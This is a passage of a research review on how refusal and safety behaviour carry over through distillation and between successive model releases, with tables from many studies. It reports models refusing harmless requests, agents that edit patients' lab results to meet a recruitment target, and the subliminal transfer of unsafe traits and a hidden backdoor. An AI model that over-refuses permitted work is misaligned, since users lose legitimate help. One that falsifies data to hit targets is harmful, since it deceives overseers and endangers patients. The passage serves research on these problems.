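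The order of the two models in the KL divergence also matters. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) proves that when the student comes first, as in the on-policy loss above, the training signal can nearly vanish while the two models still differ greatly. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and the teacher refuses a request 99% of the time while the student refuses it 0.1% of the time. The gradient on the student's score for refusing has size 0.989 for KL(p_T ‖ p_S), but only 0.0115 for KL(p_S ‖ p_T), about 86 times smaller. A student trained with the second loss should therefore be much faster at strengthening refusals it already sometimes makes than at learning new ones. Strauss and colleagues confirmed the general effect on a coding task, where students had to learn unfamiliar software interfaces, rather than on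 refusals.

### Reasoning models distilled from R1

DeepSeek's distilled models are the best-known student models. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained the teacher, R1, with a safety reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts, but documented no safety training for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students. The students' safety had to come from R1's samples or from their own starting weights. Probes trained on the base models also work on these students, but that is evidence only about the starting weights.

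*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared all three models for the 70-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek made this student from Llama 3.3, a chat model that Meta had already trained for safety. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (start) | R1 (teacher) | Distilled 70B (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
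| AirBench, broad safety policies | 52.9 | 51.6 | 46.0 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 7.4 | 22.3 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 49.6 | 43.2 |
| Phishing a simulated victim | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On AirBench and the code interpreter test, the student was less safe than both its starting model and its teacher. But it also fully refused 4.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2.4%, though that is a difference of only five prompts. Within AirBench, it was 11 percentage points safer than Llama on hate and toxicity, and more than 20 points less safe on categories such as security risks. Moving a single threshold would not make the student safer in some categories and less safe in others, so it seems to apply different thresholds to different kinds of harm.

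Some of the drop may come from a greater ability to help with harmful requests rather than a greater willingness to do so. On most of these tests, Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it contained nothing useful for the harmful request, and a model that reasons well can provide more useful information.

The student's ability to recognise harmful content may have changed less. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six distilled models on identifying risky content in Chinese. They averaged 74.0% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the models they started from.

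### Distilling on harmless tasks

R1 was also a questionable teacher of safety, since *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that it gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. But a student's safety can deteriorate even when its teacher is an ordinary chat model and all the training prompts are harmless.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models from larger ones in the same families: Llama-3.2-3B from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B from Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen2.5-3B from Qwen2.5-7B. They used Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss rewarded predicting the reference answers, and the other half was the probability loss. They trained one version of each student with its chat template and another with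 plain text, then tested both with the chat template. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Student | Test | Before | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
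| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Much of this loss didn't come from the teacher. When the researchers trained the models on the reference answers alone with the chat template, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's to 41.7%, about the same as with distillation. The exception was Llama on HarmBench, where the rate was 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have made that result worse.

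Budathoki and colleagues suggest that chat-formatted training overwrites the link between the template's markers and refusal, and they consider the student's template the main cause. Their results don't fit this explanation very well. Llama's HarmBench rate was 13.4% when only the student used the chat template and 11.4% when only the teacher did, both close to the original 12.2%. The large increases came when the teacher and student used the same format, including plain text in Llama's case.

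The refusal direction moved much further after training with the chat template than after training on plain text. Its cosine similarity with the original student's direction fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for plain text. Llama's HarmBench rate still more than doubled after plain-text training, even though its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original and separated harmful from harmless prompts as widely as before. The direction may have missed whatever changed for HarmBench requests, because the researchers computed it from SORRY-Bench prompts, on which Llama's behaviour hardly changed.

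### A medical student less safe than its teacher

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), Jahan and Sun used a teacher from a different line of models. They collected answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, to 25,000 ordinary medical questions and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on them with LoRA. The training data contained no harmful requests and therefore no refusals of them. On 50 harmful medical prompts, a safety classifier flagged 23 replies from the original Llama, 33 from Meditron and 43 from the student. On 5,000 generated prompts, the rates were 48%, 49% and 65%, respectively.

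The researchers also report that the student and teacher got different verdicts on 10 of the 50 prompts, the student and original on 22, and the teacher and original on 16. These counts imply that the student failed on all 33 prompts that its teacher failed on, 22 of the 23 that the original Llama failed on, and 8 that both the teacher and the original had handled safely.

The complete overlap with the teacher may reflect inheritance, since *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately. But some prompts are probably hard for any model, and a student that fails on 43 of 50 would share most of almost any model's failures. The 8 new failures are more informative, since the student can't have copied them from either model's behaviour on those prompts.

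Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers but safety does not. Their evidence that medical skill transfers is weak. By one common measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers to harmless questions were less like Meditron's (0.42) than the original Llama's were (0.50), although another measure slightly favoured the student. The safety scores are also hard to interpret, because Meditron refused 86% of the harmful prompts, yet the classifier flagged 66% of its replies.

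### When the teacher's refusals are in the data

The obvious remedy is to include harmful requests in the training prompts and let the student imitate the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this with about 28,000 prompts in ten languages (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, 2026). The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the test prompts. The table shows how often the three students gave unsafe replies before and after training.

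| Student | Before | After, all replies | After, simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students moved away from the teacher's rate, although Llama's increase was not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that the teacher's more nuanced replies caused this. A language model classed 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as careful answers about controversial history or attempts to steer an unsafe role-play toward something harmless. The last column shows the results of training only on the simple refusals.

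A boundary reply shows the student that the teacher engaged with a dangerous-looking prompt, but not why it judged that answer acceptable. The student could easily learn to engage with such prompts in general. Still, the improvement in the last column doesn't show that the students learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as the teacher does. A model trained only on refusals may refuse more requests of every kind, and Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

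In Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the training data, the Qwen student produced about 10 percentage points fewer unintelligible or irrelevant replies than before and correspondingly more unsafe ones. It had apparently become better at writing these languages, so more of its harmful replies made sense. This part of Qwen's increase in unsafe replies was therefore not a change in its concept of harm.

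### A teacher that has learned safety from the start

Students sometimes gain safety from a teacher. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages as safe text, refusals or moral lessons. Such a model keeps refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning that would weaken ordinary safety training. Shang and colleagues wanted to pass this durability on to models with normal pretraining.

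Their students generated continuations of prompts from SafeLM's safety data and were trained to match SafeLM's predictions for each token. This on-policy loss had a weight of 0.7. A loss on ordinary instruction and safety data had the remaining 0.3, to keep the students useful. The researchers then fine-tuned each student on maths problems and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four tests.

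| Student | Teacher and method | Before maths | After maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | none, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| | ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| | SafeLM, teacher's replies | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| | SafeLM, on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none, ordinary safety training | 0.6% | 18.7% |
| | SafeLM, on-policy | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | none, ordinary safety training | 0.5% | 16.7% |
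| | SafeLM, on-policy | 0.4% | 11.9% |

SmolLM2 is SafeLM's counterpart with standard pretraining. With this student, the researchers found that the teacher had to have learned safety in pretraining and had to supervise the student's own text. If either condition was missing, the student lost its safety about as easily as one with no teacher. Their explanation for the second condition is that SafeLM seldom starts a harmful reply, so a student trained on its replies never sees what to do after starting one. Supervising the student's own text, called on-policy training, lets the teacher correct the student at that point. On-policy training also cut the probability of several harmful words almost to SafeLM's level, far more than training on SafeLM's replies did.

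The evidence for the second condition is confounded because the comparison changes both the loss and which model writes the training text. The on-policy version used KL(p_S ‖ p_T), while the version trained on the teacher's replies used KL(p_T ‖ p_S).

Transfer to the two Llama models was weaker. These models split text into different tokens from SafeLM, so the researchers had to group the tokens that covered the same stretch of text. When the researchers instead paired tokens by position, the 3B student's final rate was 23.6%, worse than with no teacher. Even with the tokens grouped correctly, distillation didn't help on every test. On JailbreakBench, one of the four tests, the distilled 8B model ended at 18% and the ordinary one at 15%.

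It is doubtful that any of this amounts to passing on a concept of harm. Before the maths training, every student in the table, including those with no teacher, refused nearly all the harmful requests, because all of them had trained on ordinary safety data. SafeLM mainly helped those refusals last. But when at least a fifth of the maths data was replaced with unsafe answers, the distilled SmolLM2 did no better than the ordinary one, while SafeLM itself remained much safer.

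### Students that refuse much less or much more than their teachers

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two extensions can differ widely. Li, An and colleagues made a teacher from each of four chat models by adding the model's own refusal direction to its activations at every token. These teachers refused nearly everything. One declined to explain how to clean a showerhead, on the grounds that this could harm the user's health and the environment.

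The students were unsteered copies of the same models. They trained on-policy on only 100 prompts, all harmful, and the loss covered 50 tokens associated with refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The table compares refusals of 805 ordinary, harmless instructions with the average success rate of harmful requests on seven tests.

| Model | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, teacher | Harmless refused, student | Harmful succeeded, original → student |
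|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 96.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% → 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 94.9% | 2.7% | 4.6% → 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% | 5.3% → 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 99.9% | 1.2% | 3.8% → 3.5% |

A teacher that refuses everything and one with good judgment behave the same on the 100 training prompts, so the student could not learn from them that its teacher also refuses harmless requests, such as those about showerheads. The student kept its own distinction between harmful and harmless requests and applied it more strictly. The two Qwen models are better evidence for this than the Llama models, which trained with a learning rate ten times lower and changed little in either respect. However, even the Qwen students refused nearly twice as many harmless instructions as before, on a test made up mostly of easy cases. Harder prompts, like those in XSTest, might reveal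 a larger change.

This method relies on the student's existing refusals, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same limit when the teacher is a copy of the student instructed to refuse. The student gained more when the instruction turned more of the copy's answers into refusals, so models might benefit less if later training had overwritten their safety knowledge. In both methods, the concept of harm comes from the student's starting weights.

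Strauss and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, refused 17.5% of the harmless requests in a set called WildJailbreak, but a Qwen3-1.7B student ended up refusing nearly all of them. The cause was a version of on-policy distillation that compares whole replies instead of one token at a time. They show that it trains the student as if the teacher's probability for each token v were proportional to

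p_T(v) · exp(−K(v))

where K(v) is the KL between the two models' continuations after v. The student therefore favours openings after which it already agrees with its teacher, even if the teacher rarely uses them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models probably agree on how to finish one.

Suppose the teacher refuses a request 20% of the time, and K is 1 after the opening of a refusal and 6 after the opening of a helpful answer. The weights are 0.2 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.074 for refusing and 0.8 × e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.002 for helping, so the student learns to refuse about 97% of the time. Token-level losses did not cause this problem.

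### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, students have mostly not learned how their teacher behaves outside the training prompts. Cloud and colleagues found an important exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher with some trait, such as a love of cats, continues sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences can acquire the trait, although the data has nothing to do with cats. This happens most reliably when the teacher and student come from the same model.

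A simplified calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produced the trait. On an unrelated prompt, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

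Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So a small training step on any prompt moves the student partly in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it, never against it. If the two models started from different weights, this argument doesn't link the student's step to the change that gave the teacher its trait.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's loss of refusal passes to its student in this way. They weakened refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction, and had these teachers answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained unaltered copies of the same models on the answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

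| Steering strength | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the student's increase divided by the teacher's, each measured from its baseline without steering. At the highest steering strength, the ratio is (33 − 2)/(97 − 1) = 0.32 for Llama and (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had almost stopped refusing, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe. Because 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate at the highest strength, Llama's ratio of 0.25 at strength 0.20 is more reliable.

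In the first row, training on harmless answers from an unaltered copy of the same model barely reduced safety, whereas the earlier studies by Budathoki and colleagues and by Jahan and Sun found large losses after training on harmless data. One possible reason is that training on a model's own answers changes its weights less than training on answers from people or other models.

The study can't show that the transfer was entirely hidden, because answers to ordinary questions can differ in visible ways, such as by carrying fewer warnings, and a student could learn from that. The researchers also didn't steer teachers along random directions to check that the effect is specific to refusal. *Mechanist* (2026) has a better control for the data, but it tests a different trait. After training only on safe answers from a teacher with an unsafe tendency, a student answered 48.6% of a set of laboratory-safety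 questions unsafely. The rate was 20.3% before training, and 18.3% for a student trained on safe answers from a regular teacher.

Filtering the data may therefore not be enough. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits were passed on even when the training text had been paraphrased or contradicted them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that undesirable dispositions can also pass from a model that only scores the student's answers, though it found no transfer of a preference when the judge was built on a different model. The effect is also too unreliable for a developer to use to pass on a good concept of harm. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transferring a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack, but finds the effect sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes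 acquired a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

It is also unclear whether the students in these experiments acquire a concept at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if a teacher loves owls and its student then favours them, the student may have acquired the preference or only a tendency to mention owls. Similarly, König and colleagues suppressed their teachers' refusals, but Zhao and colleagues had found that a model's refusal direction is largely separate from its representation of harm. So the students may have learned only to comply more often, while still representing the same requests as harmful.

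## Do successive released models refuse the same requests?

Developers keep the weights of many of the most widely used models private, so outsiders can't probe or steer them. But anyone with access to a model and its successor can send both the same requests and compare the replies. This is the most direct way to compare what the two models' concepts of harm cover, as long as each model's refusals reflect what it treats as harmful.

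### The same refusal rate can hide different refusals

Suppose researchers send 100 requests to a parent and its successor, and each model refuses 40. They may not be the same 40. Pairing the two replies to each request shows how many requests switched:

| | Successor refuses | Successor answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent refuses | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Parent answers | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

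The successor and its parent both refuse 40% of the requests, but each refuses 15 that the other answers.

The standard test for paired counts like these is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests that switched. If b requests are newly refused and c are newly answered, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A large value means that most of the switches went one way. Here it is 1/30, or about 0.03, so the test finds no difference in refusal rate between the models. McNemar's test only detects a change in that rate, so checking whether there was a change in which requests were refused requires looking at b and c themselves.

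Even these counts can mislead, because chat models usually generate text partly at random and may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. Suppose a single model always refuses 10 of the 100 requests, never refuses 30, and refuses each of the other 60 half the time. Running this model twice on all 100 requests produces, on average, the same counts as the table above.

Researchers can reduce this noise by repeating each request and taking the majority result. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but two majority results, each from five runs, disagree 11% of the time.

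### Three versions of Claude Opus

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) makes a paired comparison of this kind between three successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. It uses 141 requests for help with protein research, arranged in 47 sets of three. The requests in each set share the same task, but the target protein becomes more dangerous. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds to a human receptor (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning that the research could help or harm people).

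The researchers sent each request to each model five times in May 2026, and had three models from other companies classify the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that were refusals.

| Requests | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9 | 33.3 | 76.6 |
| Borderline | 91.9 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Dual-use | 100 | 100 | 100 |

By majority vote, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same requests, and Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more. If each of the 23 had been equally likely to switch either way, the chance of them all switching in the same direction would be about one in 4 million. Among individual runs, three switched to a refusal and three to an answer between 4.5 and 4.6, while 112 switched to a refusal and one to an answer between 4.6 and 4.7.

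Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were of benign requests, mostly to design proteins, and two were of borderline requests for help writing code. A lower threshold for harm, similar to the threshold shifts in frozen detectors, would be enough to produce this pattern.

Weidener and colleagues call the update a regression because Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests but no more harmful ones. However, the benchmark left no room for improvement on harmful requests, because all three versions refused every dual-use request and all 15 additional requests that the researchers wrote to be clearly harmful. Whether a model should refuse every dual-use request is also debatable, since these were framed as legitimate research.

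### Was it the model or a filter?

These refusals may not come from the models themselves. Developers often run separate classifiers that block a request or a reply, which users see as a refusal. When Weidener and colleagues sent the 15 clearly harmful requests, every Claude refusal was marked as filtered by Anthropic's service. In a follow-up test of Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts, most refusals were marked the same way. The researchers therefore attribute their results to Anthropic's service as a whole, not specifically to the models' weights.

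A shared filter would explain why Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on all 141 requests. The 23 new refusals could then come from a stricter filter, with no change in how the model itself represents harm. In its release note, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as having a "similar safety profile" to Opus 4.6, which fits either explanation.

Opus 4.7 was also unusually strict on a second benchmark. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that they think models should refuse for general users, and 144 that they think models should answer. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the 144, while Opus 4.6 and 4.8 answered 86% to 89%. The stricter behaviour therefore seems to have partly reversed one release later.

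The two benchmarks gave different results for Sonnet 4.6, however. In RefusalBench it refused about as many benign requests as Opus 4.6 did, but in BioTIER it was even stricter than Opus 4.7. How strict a release looks evidently depends on the requests, and perhaps on when the researchers sent them.

### The same model on two dates

Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first test, with the same prompts and grading. The table shows the percentage of the 398 dangerous prompts that each model refused, along with the figure for an earlier model from the same developer.

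| Earlier model | Refused | Retested model | First test | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 77.3 | Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 series | 9–12 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |

GPT-5.5 changed more between the two tests than it differed from GPT-5.4 in the first test. The fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 6 or 21 percentage points, depending on the test date. For Grok, even the direction of the change depends on the date. Random variation is unlikely to explain shifts this large, because the researchers ran every prompt 10 times.

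The change in Gemini 3.1 Pro probably comes from a filter, because Google's API (the interface through which programs use the model) produced none of its refusals in the first test but almost all in July. All four models' answers to harmless prompts barely changed. A developer can therefore considerably change which dangerous requests a product refuses without releasing a new model or blocking many more harmless requests.

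Whether a model refuses can also depend on the interface. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to rate the reliability of pseudo-scientific claims about human populations. One model refused in all 15 runs through one interface, but the same version gave a score of 25 every time through the API. Refusals of this kind appeared in two model families and weakened in both within one version cycle.

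To isolate the effect of a new release, researchers would need to test the new model and its parent at the same time and through the same interface. Testing the parent twice would also show how much its refusals vary between tests.

### Do model families keep their habits?

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running open models on their own computers, where the weights stay fixed and no hidden filter intervenes. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open chat models this way, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters. One of the tests used ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about demographic groups. Llama-2-7B refused 6.6% of the benign prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6%, and both gave harmful replies to fewer than 0.12% of the toxic ones. Qwen models refused few benign prompts in every generation.

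Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behavior is more stable within model families than between them. Their evidence is suggestive but covers too few generations for the differences between families to be statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusing benign prompts and 0.14 for harmful replies). Stable refusal rates also don't show that successive models refuse the same requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people, about twice its average, and a successor could have the same average but distribute its refusals quite differently across groups.

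Some habits seem to persist while refusal rates change. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examined how 60 models respond when a user pushes them to give in. Newer models gave in less often, but how they resisted, such as by warning the user or offering an alternative, depended on the developer.

The BioTIER results show that failures to refuse can persist too. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep confidential, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly answered. But most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt on that theme, so this looks more like a failure common to the field than one that Claude models inherited from their predecessors.

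In BioTIER, a stricter model usually refused nearly every prompt that a more permissive one did, plus some others. The Grok models were an exception, since they refused a noticeably different set of prompts from models with similar overall refusal rates.

Other comparisons found large changes within families. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers to four models that accept both text and images, and later to their successors. People rated how harmful the replies were. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Mistral's Pixtral Large gave somewhat fewer harmful answers than Pixtral 12B, while Alibaba's Qwen models changed little. Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the least safe.

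The sizes of these changes are uncertain because Ford and colleagues report percentage changes that don't match their own success rates, and they used different groups of raters for the two generations. The increases for GPT and Claude are large enough that the direction is probably right.

Safety records are also mixed when models act as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 40 scenarios where they are under pressure to meet a target. In one, an agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but finds only 30 who are eligible. Some agents edit the lab results of ineligible patients.

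The researchers compared nine successors with their predecessors on the same scenarios. The share of runs with serious violations fell in five pairs and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and 5.5.

When the researchers later had the models judge their own violations, Grok 4.20 rated 94% of them unethical and GPT-5.5 rated 82%. The successors could still recognise most violations, so the increases probably reflect a change in how they act on that recognition. However, the models may recognise a violation more easily in a finished record than while they are working towards a target.

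### When the developer changes the rule

A successor may refuse different requests because its developer wanted it to. OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier ChatGPT models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which a model can often answer safely in general terms but not in detail.

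Under the new approach, called safe completion, OpenAI judges the model's reply during training instead of the user's request. It penalizes replies that break its policies, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards the rest for being helpful. In an example from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a user asks for detailed specifications for igniting fireworks. The older model o3 supplies them, while GPT-5 declines to give specifics but offers general safety guidance and a checklist of questions for suppliers.

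This example would be hard to place in a paired table because GPT-5 partly refuses and partly answers. It also doesn't show that GPT-5 represents the request as more harmful than o3 did. Both models might detect the same risk, and GPT-5 might have learned to respond to it differently.

The new approach may also explain why Ford and colleagues found fewer refusals in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. It doesn't explain why they found more harmful answers, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5 is both safer and more helpful than o3. Both findings could be true, because Ford and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a different model than OpenAI did and used different prompts.

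In one case, Anthropic changed the rules for blocking requests without changing the model. It launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, Opus 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's written rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. The classifier still blocks some questions that Anthropic considers very likely harmless, as a safety margin, so the set of blocked requests was never meant to match what Anthropic considers harmful.

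The rules also vary among releases of Meta's Llama Guard classifiers. *Llama-Guard-3-1B* was trained on 13 hazard categories, while *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 for Llama Guard 3, including abuse of code interpreters. If one version flags a request to misuse a code interpreter and another doesn't, the reason may be their different category lists rather than what the models learned about harm.

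Llama Guard also shows that an overall score can stay the same when a model's behavior changes. The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports the same F1 score on XSTest as Llama Guard 2, with a lower false-positive rate. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags. If the scores are exactly equal, the newer model must also miss more unsafe prompts, which would make it more permissive on both safe and unsafe prompts.

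### Telling a new rule from a changed concept

One way to tell whether two releases differ in their written rules or in how they interpret them is to give both the same rule. Llama Guard makes this easy because users can put their own descriptions of the hazard categories in the prompt. Researchers could give two releases identical descriptions and have them classify the same requests. If the classifications differed under the default rules but match under the shared one, the rule explains the difference. If they still differ, the models probably interpret the rule differently.

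A similar test could work for chat models. Researchers would ask both models whether each request meets a written definition of harm, and separately ask them to carry it out. Suppose the parent refuses to find a stranger's address and the successor complies. If both classify the request as harmful under the definition, the successor has probably kept the concept but follows a different rule, or no longer refuses requests it recognizes as harmful. If only the parent does, the successor's concept of harm may have become narrower. This would not be conclusive, because training on a new policy could also change how a model applies the definition. The researchers would also need access without external filters, which could block the question before it reaches the model.

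The kinds of requests that switch are also evidence of why a successor refuses differently. A new rule about biology should mainly affect biology requests, so if the successor also starts to help people find strangers' addresses, the rule doesn't fully explain the change. Outsiders could make this comparison only if developers published their rules in enough detail to predict which requests should change.

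A developer could test this more directly by training the successor twice, once under the old rule and once under the new one. Comparing the two versions would show the effect of the rule, and comparing the old-rule version with the parent would show what changed for other reasons. The old-rule version would probably still differ somewhat from the parent, because Chang and colleagues' separately pretrained models refused different requests despite identical safety training.
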